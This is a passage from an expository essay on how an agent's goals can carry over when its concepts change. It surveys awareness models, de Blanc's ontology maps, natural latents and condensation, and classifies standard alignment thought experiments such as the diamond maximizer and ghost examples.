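The models so far describe concepts and leave out degrees of belief. Epistemologists have mostly studied degrees of belief and ignored awareness, and Hill (2013), in *Awareness and equilibrium*, examines their reason for doing so. According to a view he illustrates from Isaac Levi, epistemologists should study an agent's commitments, the beliefs she would acknowledge if she were fully aware. These commitments form an equilibrium, and growing awareness brings her closer to it without changing it.

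Hill points out that this works only if a change in awareness, without any new information, never alters an agent's commitments. Otherwise, the order in which she became aware of things might affect what she ended up believing, and there might then be no single set of beliefs that she would hold if she were fully aware.

He gives three apparent counterexamples.

- An air-traffic controller told ground control the position of a flight ten minutes ago and has not thought about it since. When a colleague mentions the flight, he no longer believes that it is at that position.
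- A doctor was an expert on a certain disease two years ago, but has not treated it or read about it since. When a patient with the disease arrives, he remembers which drug he used to favour, but no longer trusts his opinion enough to prescribe it.
- In 2008, a climate scientist predicted how large the hole in the ozone layer would be at the end of 2009. In January 2010, someone asks him how large it is. He suspends judgement, because other researchers have measured it or soon will.

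One could reply that the reminder gives each of them new information, such as how much time has passed. Hill answers that they might have known the time all along. Hill also considers whether the doctor learns that he has not kept up with research. But if the doctor had known two years ago that he was about to stop reading, he would have had no reason to abandon his opinion then.

A second reply is that their beliefs had already changed before anyone reminded them. But then the change must have happened while they were receiving no relevant information and thinking about other things, which the major formal models of belief do not allow. Hill calls the principle that these models share *constant doxastic rest*, and argues that giving it up would require extensive changes to the models.

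The doctor's case is the most convincing of the three examples, because he has lost confidence in a general claim about a drug. The controller can still believe that the flight was at that position ten minutes ago, which is a different proposition from its being there now. The climate scientist may be as confident in his prediction as ever, but see no point in relying on it when someone has a measurement. But all three men have the concepts they need, and have only stopped attending to a question.

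Hill's worry about equilibrium applies beyond his examples. An agent can have a single set of commitments only if a single set of terms can state them all. An agent that moves from describing particles by fixed values to describing them with quantum theory has two descriptions with no common refinement, so it is not obvious which terms its equilibrium should use, or whether its old commitments have any place in it.

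Hill's earlier paper, *Awareness dynamics* (2010), gives a formal model of awareness change. It isolates changes that involve no revision of beliefs, so it leaves out any revision that a new concept might call for. Its logic describes these changes from the point of view of an external observer, not that of the agent. The observer needs a language that covers what the agent thinks both before and after the change, so the model assumes a translation between the two from the start.

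### Halpern and Piermont's shadow propositions

In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont give a rule for credences that takes the agent's own point of view and lets her suspect that she is missing something. Each state in their model has its own language, the set of propositions that are true or false there. The agent can consider it possible that she is in a state whose language includes *shadow propositions*, which are placeholders for things she has not conceived of. She can also consider it possible that she is in a state without any, where she is already aware of everything.

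When she becomes aware of a new proposition p, she changes her credences as follows:

1. She rules out every state that has no shadow proposition for p to replace.
2. She rescales the credences of the remaining states, as in conditionalization.
3. In each remaining state, she considers which shadow proposition might have stood for p. Each answer gives a new state, in which p takes the place of that shadow proposition and has the same truth value.

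If the agent had credence c(t) in an old state t, and total credence C in the states she does not rule out, then the new states derived from t together get credence c(t)/C. She chooses how to divide this among them. In Halpern and Piermont's simplest example, she starts with a single state that has two shadow propositions, one true and one false. If she gives probability α to the hypothesis that p was the true one, her credence in p is α, and the model does not determine α.

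A growth in awareness can therefore change an agent's relative confidence in propositions she already understood. Halpern and Piermont describe someone who is almost sure she is fully aware, and who sees another person acting strangely. She concludes that he is probably irrational. Then she becomes aware of something she had missed, and finds it more likely that he had a good reason.

| State | Credence before | Credence after |
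|---|---|---|
| She is missing nothing, and he is rational | 0.09 | ruled out |
| She is missing nothing, and he is irrational | 0.81 | ruled out |
| She is missing something, and he is rational | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| She is missing something, and he is irrational | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Her credence that he is rational rises from 0.15 to 0.6, although nobody has told her anything about him. Under reverse Bayesianism, she would have kept her old odds of 15 to 85. Her change of mind seems reasonable, and the explanation is familiar: in effect, she has conditionalized on a proposition she already understood, that she had been missing something.

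This explanation works only if she gave that proposition some credence. Someone who had been certain that she was aware of everything would be the most surprised by a discovery, yet the model would place no constraint on her new beliefs, just as conditionalization does not apply to evidence with a prior probability of 0.

Halpern and Piermont also show how the interpretation of a new term can affect behaviour. In their example, a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a customer, depending on the restaurant's quality. The customer does not know that restaurants have official ratings. He assigns the three quality levels probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so he would pay up to 1.75. The owner of a middle-quality restaurant is deciding whether to display her rating. If the customer understands it correctly, he will pay up to 2. But he might think that the worst restaurants get the same rating. He would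 then consider this restaurant twice as likely to be of the worst quality as of middle quality, and would pay only 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 4/3. If the owner has to fix her price first, displaying the rating is profitable only if the customer has more than a 7/8 chance of understanding it, since 7/8 · 2 = 1.75.

The customer is unsure of the restaurant's quality, but he knows what quality is and how much he values it, so his preferences need no translation.

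Of the models considered here, Halpern and Piermont's comes closest to letting an agent be uncertain about translation, but she can be uncertain only about which placeholder a new proposition replaces. Her old propositions keep their names, and in each new state they have the same truth values as in the old state it came from. Halpern and Piermont write that an agent's entire subjective view may change when she becomes more aware. In their model, that is true of her credences but not of the meanings of her old terms. Each new state comes from exactly one old state, so no new possibility can fall under two old ones. The model therefore has the same difficulty with simultaneity as Steele and Stefánsson's.

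### What each model leaves to the modeller

None of these models derives a translation by comparing the old terms with the new ones or gives a rule for carrying over an agent's goals. The two that represent concepts as a network and the one that represents them as a space allow the most drastic conceptual changes, but they don't include credences. Halpern and Piermont give a precise rule for credences, but their model requires the agent's old terms to stay unchanged.

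| Model | What changes | What the modeller supplies | Translation of old terms | Credences | Preferences over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thagard | Links and nodes in a network of concepts | Both networks | Presupposed | None | None |
| Bozdağ | A conceptual structure, by revision and removal | The new information and a ranking of structures | Presupposed: concepts with the same name are the same | None | None |
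| Gärdenfors and Zenker | The dimensions of a conceptual space and the laws within it | Both spaces | Carried over for dimensions that survive, otherwise missing | None | None |
| Hill | What the agent is aware of | A language for the agent's thoughts before and after | Presupposed | None: beliefs are not revised | None |
| Halpern and Piermont | States, as new propositions replace shadow propositions | The shadow propositions and the probability of each way to replace them | Presupposed: old propositions stay fixed | Conditionalization, if the agent thought she might be missing something | Fixed in the restaurant example, otherwise none |

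## Translations found by matching the structure of two models

In the models above, the translation between old and new terms is given. Alignment researchers have tried to find such a translation by comparing an agent's models of the world before and after the change.

### De Blanc's maps between models

For his method, de Blanc defines an ontology as a *finite state model*, which has a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the agent replaces its model.

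To carry a goal over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that sends each new state w to old states s with certain probabilities. If U is the old utility function, the utility of w is the average

U′(w) = Σ φ(s | w)U(s).

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to such a pairing. He therefore adds a map ψ from old states to new ones (which he writes as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse) and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives.

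De Blanc measures the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is 0 if the distributions p and q are identical, and infinite if q gives probability 0 to something that p treats as possible. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, he minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

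(The formula in his paper has an extra map in both terms for sensor readings, so the matrix sizes do not fit. This version follows his description in words.)

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a search program ten times from random starting points, and the best result was this map:

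| New cell | Old cell, with probability | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating a state from either model to the other and back nearly recovers the original. That is a fair description of the old cells, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise nearly always becomes one of its neighbours.

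De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. The search also found several *local optima*, maps that no small change would improve but that are not the best overall. He suggests that a programmer might write a utility function for one simple ontology and translate it into many others before switching on the agent.

### The method applied to refinement, expansion and retraction

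The wrapped book shows what the method does with simpler changes. Suppose an agent has unwrapped the book and has only one action, reading a page, which leaves the book as it was. Its sensor reading is either "prose" or "verse". One can work out the best maps by hand:

| Change | Old states | New states | Best map φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | novel, poetry | paperback novel, hardback novel, poetry | both kinds of novel go to "novel", and poetry to "poetry" |
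| Expansion | novel, poetry | novel, short stories, poetry | novels and short stories go to "novel", and poetry to "poetry" |
| Retraction | novel, poetry, spell book (in verse) | novel, poetry | novels go to "novel", and poetry to "poetry" or "spell book", with probability 1/2 each |

Both kinds of novel inherit the utility of a novel, as they should in a refinement. The minimum is 2 bits rather than 0 because translating into the old terms and back loses the distinction between paperbacks and hardbacks.

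The expansion has the same matrices as the refinement, because short stories are in prose and the agent's sensor cannot distinguish them from novels. The method therefore treats short stories as a type of novel. An agent that wanted a novel would value short stories just as much, although nobody had decided how good they would be. Each new state's probabilities under φ must sum to 1, so the method has to match every new state to old ones, even when it has no counterpart among them.

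The retraction gives a worse result. Suppose a child assigns a utility of 4 to a novel, 2 to poetry and 10 to a spell book. After the child stops thinking of magic, poetry gets a utility of (2 + 10)/2 = 6, so the child prefers poetry to a novel because poetry resembles the spell books the child no longer believes in. The child's credence in the spell book makes no difference, because credences do not appear in the quantity that de Blanc minimizes. Averaging would make more sense if the child had merged two real kinds of book into one, but the matrices would be the same in both cases.

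If the new model allows a reading that the old one ruled out, the quantity is infinite for every map, so the method cannot choose between maps. For instance, short stories might show a list of titles, a reading to which the old model gave probability 0. If the old model had instead given this reading the same tiny probability for novels and for poetry, the quantity would be finite. But by symmetry, mapping short stories to "novel" would score as well as mapping them to "poetry".

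Symmetry can cause errors even when the model doesn't change. Suppose the book is still wrapped and the agent sees only the wrapping. "Novel" and "poetry" then play identical roles in the model, so a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't. An agent that wanted a novel could end up wanting poetry. Matching states by name could prevent this, but de Blanc deliberately ignores names because a new model may not keep them.

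### Natural latents

While de Blanc's method compares two particular models, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which concepts an agent can count on finding in any good model. A *latent* (variable) is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations. In their set-up, two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

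A *natural latent* satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Once someone knows its value, X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

For example, suppose two weather stations on a small island each report the wind, which is either north or south, and whether it is raining at the station. The wind is always the same at both, and the rain at each is independent of everything else. Alice explains the reports by the wind. Her latent satisfies redundancy, because either report reveals the wind, and mediation, because the reports have nothing else in common. Bob explains them by four pressure patterns, two of which bring north wind and two south. Anyone who knows Bob's pattern can work out Alice's wind, so if she wanted a north wind, she could adopt Bob's model and keep her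 goal. The reverse does not hold, because each wind could come from either of two patterns.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this works in general. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each of their latents satisfies mediation. Then Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. By redundancy, one can calculate Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

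The "only if" part holds because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which gives redundancy. As a reader of *Natural Latents* pointed out, this step requires the guarantee to cover every possible Bob. A particular pair of agents may be able to translate a latent that is not natural, but Alice cannot count on that before she knows Bob's model.

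The theorem also holds approximately. Its measure of error is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a quantity, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is usually the same in both batches, and someone who has seen only the second has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. The theorem therefore implies that anyone who knows the bias can work out Carol's majority with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

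The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not satisfy mediation. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and we could not predict that number from knowing only that the flips are mostly heads. Carol can still recover the majority from the bias, because the proof of the "if" part uses only redundancy on Alice's side.

The bias has the opposite problem, because it explains everything the batches have in common but no finite number of tosses reveals it exactly. An earlier, weaker definition covers such cases. A *stochastic* natural latent has to satisfy mediation, but redundancy requires only that, once you know either observation, the other adds no information about the latent. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that whenever an approximate latent of this type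 exists, so does one that satisfies the stronger definition. They later found an error in it and posted a new proof in August 2026.

In a reader's example, the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether someone in the room has goosebumps, and observing either one gives the same information about the temperature. The variable that satisfies the stronger definition is then something like "warm enough for the mirror to fog", rather than the temperature itself. An agent could therefore rely on the theorem if it only wanted the room to be that warm, but not if it wanted exactly 22 degrees.

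Many observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share a feature that accounts for all the dependence between them. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate ones to be more common. Their main example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated parts are nearly independent. So de Blanc's agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature has a promising goal to carry over to a new theory.

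### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of the world contains many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, introduced in 2025, covers whole systems of latents. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible, whatever the visitors ask.

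Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation* that the entropy of a quantity is close to the shortest average length of a code for it. No arrangement of notebooks can therefore record the answers in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy. In the island example, the wind and the rain at each station each have an entropy of 1 bit if their two possible values are equally likely. A visitor may ask for the first station's report, the second's or both.

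| Arrangement | First report | Second report | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook for each report | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| One for the wind and one for the rain at each station | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Lowest possible | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum every time, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. Both questions share the wind notebook, which contains the natural latent.

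Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same questions must match. More exactly, the combined contents of a notebook and all the notebooks that have the same tags and more determine the contents of the corresponding collection in the other system, and vice versa. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) puts the idea this way: any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on what its concepts are.

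Gillen and Chiang's example has 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly on most sets of points. So does a neural network that generates all the points from a single hidden vector, except on the full set. A model with separate latents for the centres of the clusters and groups scores much better, though not perfectly, because a single point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

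Sometimes no arrangement comes close to the minimum. Suppose the questions are whether one fair coin landed heads, whether another did, and whether the two match. Any two answers determine the third, so the entropy of all three is 2 bits. In a perfect condensation, a shared notebook's contents must follow from the answer to any one question it is tagged with. But any two of these answers are independent, so a notebook shared between them would have to be blank. That leaves three notebooks of 1 bit each, so a visitor who asks all three questions needs 3 bits.

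Two good systems may also fail to match one to one. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, in which a walker repeatedly steps left or right at random. One can summarize the walk by recording the walker's position at a time near the middle, then at a time within each half, and so on. Someone else may choose different times, so the two lists of latents do not correspond exactly. But one can infer each latent on one list fairly reliably from a few latents on the other. For example, one can closely estimate the walker's position after 50 steps from the positions recorded after 48 and 53. Eisenstat says that his strongest theorems still need less artificial examples.

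Demski also notes that condensation counts the effort of retrieving information but not the effort of computing with it, so a translation may exist that no agent has the time to work out. But unlike many of the models in the previous section, condensation allows a new latent that nobody could define in the old terms.

### What these methods can do with a reconceptualization

When two classifications cut across each other but have a common refinement, all these methods can work well. In the nine-card example, the name on each card identifies the same body for followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus. De Blanc's method would pair each body with itself, so an agent could keep wanting to draw one of Ptolemy's planets. The theorem about natural latents explains why astronomers could recover Ptolemy's "planet" even without cards. A month of careful observation is enough to show which lights move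 against the stars, so any model that fully explains how one month's observations relate to another's must contain this information.

De Blanc's method can give an answer even when the old question no longer has a fixed one. In the example of the two beacons, a single relativistic possibility fits all three old descriptions. Because φ is probabilistic, it could map this possibility to each description with probability 1/3. An agent that wanted the beacons to flash together would then get a third of the utility, as if the reference frame were chosen at random. This compromise gives no reason to accept any of the three answers.

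Natural latents do better in some of these cases. If every observer moves at no more than 10 km per second relative to the space station, their measurements of the time between flashes differ by only about 33 microseconds. For ordinary purposes, any observer can therefore tell from their own clock whether the beacons flashed together, and an agent can keep that concept when it adopts relativity. Redundancy fails for a ship moving at 60% of the speed of light, because its clocks disagree with the station's by a large fraction of a second. The two theories also predict different clock readings, so the agents no longer agree on the observations and the theorem guarantees nothing, which is better than giving a spurious answer.

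In the phlogiston example, the translation depends on the choice of observations. Suppose that X₁ is whether a candle goes out in a sample of air, and X₂ is whether a mouse suffocates in it. Both roughly indicate whether the air has too little oxygen, so "Keep the air free of phlogiston" would mean keeping enough oxygen in the air. But Priestley also found that heating the rust of a metal in inflammable air turned the rust back into metal. If X₁ is whether a gas burns and X₂ is whether heated rust turns back into metal in it, the shared feature is closer to the presence of hydrogen, and the instruction would mean keeping hydrogen out. Choosing the observations therefore requires knowing what the translation is for. A mine owner who wants to protect his miners from suffocating, for example, should choose the candle and the mouse.

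The methods fail for the move from fixed values to quantum theory. Suppose an agent's sensor shows which row or column of the Mermin–Peres square someone measured, and the three results. Since no set of fixed values obeys all the square's rules, every old state predicts some reading that quantum theory gives probability 0, so de Blanc's quantity is infinite for every map. Another measure of distance would select a map, but only the least bad one. Natural latents and condensation both start from a single probability distribution over all the observations, and the agent cannot have such a distribution for the nine quantities. These methods can still be useful for large-scale quantities such as temperature.

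### Whether matching predictions is enough to match values

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make the same predictions but describe the world very differently. Wentworth and Lorell present natural latents as a response to this problem. They point out that people understand one another, that babies learn words from a few examples, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. These observations are good evidence that many concepts are shared, though the networks may be similar partly because developers train them on similar human text and pictures.

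The problem can be severe without redundancy. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies a simple counterpart of generative neural networks, the common factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden traits from test scores. Peeters argues that the hidden factors remain partly indeterminate even if one knows how many there are and has chosen how to orient their axes.

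Suppose, for example, that a normally distributed trait explains how people's test scores are related, and that the scores account for 60% of its variance. Each person's trait is then the sum of a part predictable from the scores and an unpredictable remainder. Subtracting the remainder instead of adding it gives a second trait with exactly the same statistical relation to the scores. This trait explains the scores equally well, but its correlation with the first is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An agent built to increase the first trait might adopt a model that contains the second, and the test scores could not reveal the difference.

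Redundancy excludes this case because it leaves no remainder. But it also makes a natural latent a function of the observations, since the latent can be worked out from X₁ alone. Someone who wants to own an original painting, and not a perfect copy, cares about a difference that may not show up in any observation. If it doesn't, no natural latent can represent it.

What counts as an observation therefore matters. If X₁ and X₂ are sensor readings, two models can easily agree about them. But a goal defined by a natural latent is then about the agent's inputs, which de Blanc wanted to avoid. If X₁ and X₂ are parts of the world, such as two regions of a gas, the goal is about the world. But both models then need to describe those parts in the same terms, which a reconceptualization may prevent. Demski makes a related point about condensation, that dividing observations into variables already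 imposes a conceptual frame on them.

Even a perfect match between concepts would not always determine what an agent should want. In the four-cell corridor, the right end was also the fourth cell from the left, so the old utility function would have been the same whichever the programmer cared about. In the five-cell corridor, these are different cells. De Blanc's method selects the right end because the agent can see it, though he admits that standing one cell short of it would be just about plausible. It would be correct to stand there if the programmer had wanted the agent beside a socket in the fourth cell. Neither model contains information about which cell the programmer cared about, so the agent would have to ask, or have other evidence of why the old state was worth 1.

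## Alignment's standard examples sorted by kind

Alignment researchers usually explain ontological crises with stories, such as an agent that makes diamonds, a believer who loses her faith, or a person who wants to keep ghosts happy. These stories differ in how the old possibilities correspond to the new ones, though researchers tend to treat them as examples of one problem. In some of the best-known stories, the agent's awareness does not change.

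### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, gives the most detailed example. Its hypothetical programmers want an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They choose this goal because the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of making such a goal refer to the right things in the agent's model of the world, even after the model changes.

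A tutorial on the same problem, LessWrong's *ontology identification*, separates two difficulties. Programmers may not know what the world ultimately consists of, in which case they can't define a carbon atom exactly. They may also not know how the agent represents carbon. They could show it graphite and a diamond and see which parts of its model respond, but the agent might then find a more efficient way to store the same information, and they would have to start again. The agent would only have changed its labels, but the utility function would fail because it refers to the old ones. According to Arbital, programmers will probably run into this long before an agent discovers new physics.

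Arbital illustrates the difficulty about physics with AIXI-atomic, a variant of the universal agent AIXI. Its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms, and its utility function counts the diamond in each. A sensible agent that learned about nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and would keep making diamond. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains nuclei. The simplest explanation it has for quantum experiments is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating a quantum universe and feeding the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamond in the world outside that computer, and nobody knows what it would do as a result.

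AIXI-atomic is the standard example of an ontological crisis, but its awareness never changes. It keeps the same hypotheses and changes only its credences in them, which is ordinary learning. It goes wrong because it cannot add the hypothesis it needs.

In a variation from LessWrong, the agent does have hypotheses with other laws of physics, but its utility function finds no "carbon atoms" in them and returns 0. Suppose the agent becomes 99.9999% confident that it lives in such a universe. Every action has a utility of 0 there, so these universes don't affect its choice, and it acts as if the remaining one-in-a-million possibility were certain. This is ordinary learning too, combined with a badly written utility function.

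### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

An agent that adopts nuclear physics will find that carbon atoms come in several isotopes, including C-12 with six neutrons, C-13 with seven and C-14 with eight. This is a refinement, because the old possibility "carbon atom" splits into three. By default the old utility function carries over and counts all three as carbon. But Arbital leaves open whether a diamond maximizer should care about C-14, which forms the same bonds as other carbon but is heavier.

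Programmers could easily settle this by accident, as one of Arbital's own suggestions shows. To find carbon in an unfamiliar model, they might search for objects made of six things of one type, six of another and six of a third, which share things of the first type with four similar neighbours. If the three types are electrons, protons and neutrons, only C-12 fits the pattern. An agent that relied on this pattern would see no value in a diamond made of C-13.

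One can also dispute that this is a refinement. A simulation of classical atoms has to give each type of atom a mass, because mass affects how atoms move. If every carbon atom in the old model has the mass of C-12, then C-14 matches the old description in its bonds but not in its mass. Someone who considers mass essential will say that C-14 doesn't fall under any of the old possibilities, so the change is an expansion and the old utility function is undefined for C-14.

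Arbital compares the isotopes to chimpanzees. Someone who has met only people and rocks can easily tell which to care about as persons. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but have no recursive language, so they are neither typical persons nor typical non-persons. If the old list was "person" and "thing without a mind", adding chimpanzees is an expansion. If it was "person" and "not a person", chimpanzees must fall under one of the two, and the change is a refinement. De Canson would presumably insist on the second list, but that list doesn't settle which description fits chimpanzees.

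### Coins, pain and copies

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, until a prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot then crashes, because its utility function only accepts a list of objects with shapes and colours.

Each arrangement of particles in the house corresponds to one arrangement of coins and furniture, so this change is a refinement, the kind in which goals should carry over most easily. The robot crashes because nobody gave it the function that maps arrangements of particles to arrangements of coins. Such a function always exists in a refinement, but the agent may not know it or be able to compute it.

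Dai thinks people are in a similar position. In their everyday model, the world consists of oneself, other people and dumb matter, and pain is almost a label attached to a person. Physics has no such labels, but in practice people keep their everyday model and their goals, and use physics only for some predictions. One commenter says that learning what apples are made of has not made them harder to eat. If the arrangement of someone's particles always settles whether she is in pain, the move to physics is a refinement here too. But the discussion of Dai's essay also covers the pain of fetuses and animals, where it is less clear which everyday description is correct.

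Arbital gives another human example, the despair people may feel on hearing that there is really nothing but atoms and the void. They cannot find love or persons among the atoms, so they conclude that these do not exist, mistaking a refinement for a retraction. An agent that values only diamond made from indivisible carbon atoms makes the same mistake.

Dai doubts that people can go on as they do now if they make huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge into group minds. A commenter mentions uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, as a problem for anyone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally. Suppose Anna and Ben vote on everything, and Anna then makes nine digital copies of herself. The Annas have ten of the eleven votes if every mind counts, but only one of two if each original person counts once. "There are two people" and "there are eleven people" used to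 exclude each other, but now each is correct in one sense, and no further facts about the computers would decide between them. This is a reconceptualization in which the old question of how many people there are loses its fixed answer. Someone who thinks a person must have a living body will disagree, and say there are still two people and the copies are software.

### Gods and ghosts

Dai thinks the Alignment Forum's example, loss of faith, is hardly an ontological crisis, because a world without gods is just the special case of the old model where the number of gods is zero.

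Even ordinary learning can upset a person's goals. Another commenter describes someone who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. While she believes in God, her other preferences hardly matter because they can only break ties. Once she stops believing, they determine everything she does, even if she has never thought them through.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* uses ghosts as an example. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees or the happiness of strangers, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. They care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them, but these things are variables in their model of the world. The *pointers problem* is to work out what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model. "Tree" probably corresponds to something, because even an alien could notice that studying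 one tree reveals a lot about others. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy.

Someone who believes in ghosts but can conceive of a world without them only has to learn that she lives in one. In the debate that followed, the example became a more serious one about a person who thinks that honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives all matter because they please the ghosts of her ancestors. Suppose she has only ever considered two possibilities, "my ancestors are pleased" and "my ancestors are displeased". "There are no ghosts" falls under neither, and accepting it means giving up both, so the change is an expansion combined with a retraction.

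It becomes a reconceptualization if something else takes over the role of the ghosts, as oxygen took over much of the role of phlogiston. She might, for example, come to think of pleasing her ancestors as living by the standards they set. But she could also give up every value she had justified by the ghosts, or keep them all without a justification. The correspondence does not determine which of these she should do, and she may well not trust her first reaction.

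Wentworth also considers an AI that describes its possible actions and asks people to rank them. Some actions may not fit into people's model of the world at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. In Karni and Vierø's construction, adding such an action to the model is a refinement if its consequences are familiar, such as a larger harvest.

### The examples compared

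*Ontological Crises* (McCluskey, 2018) describes an AI that cares only about people who exist at the present time. Its programmer, who has died, thought in terms of Newton's physics. The AI then adopts relativity, under which whether a colonist in a distant galaxy has been born yet depends on the reference frame.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its human overseer thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The AI may instead represent what is at every point in space.

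The table gives the answers to the four questions about correspondence for each example.

| Example | Old and new model | Every new possibility under an old one? | Several under the same old one? | Every old one survives? | At most one old one for each? | Kind | What one can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong: more efficient storage | The same possibilities with new labels | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Relabelling | Little |
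| Arbital: AIXI-atomic | Classical universes before and after | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary learning | Little |
| Arbital: isotopes | "Carbon atom" becomes C-12, C-13 and C-14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement | An expansion if all carbon must weigh the same |
| Arbital: quantum fields | Exact classical states give way to quantum states | No | No | No | Yes | Reconceptualization without a common refinement | Nearly a refinement for amounts of diamond |
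| Arbital: chimpanzees | Persons and mindless things, then chimpanzees too | No | No | Yes | Yes | Expansion | A refinement if the old list had "not a person" |
| Dai: the robot | Household objects give way to particles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement | Particles that form no familiar object |
| Dai: pain | "In pain" and "not in pain" give way to particles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement | Fetuses and animals |
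| Dai: copies | One mind per person, then several | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reconceptualization that leaves an old question open | A refinement if copies are not people |
| Alignment Forum: loss of faith | God or no God, with different credences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary learning | An expansion if she could not conceive of atheism |
| Wentworth and later debate: ghosts | Ancestors pleased or displeased, then no ghosts | No | No | No | Yes | Expansion and retraction | A reconceptualization if something replaces the ghosts |
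| Wentworth: genetic engineering | Familiar acts, then one more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement | An expansion if the consequences are new |
| McCluskey: distant people | "Born by now" and "not yet born" lose their shared clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reconceptualization that leaves an old question open | What the AI should do about it |
| Christiano and colleagues: the vault | The overseer's three places, the AI's points in space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refinement in form | Whether it is an awareness change |

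Only three of the thirteen examples are most naturally read as reconceptualizations, and five have the form of a refinement. The move to quantum fields, the distant people and the vault are the hardest to classify.

### Diamond at different levels of description

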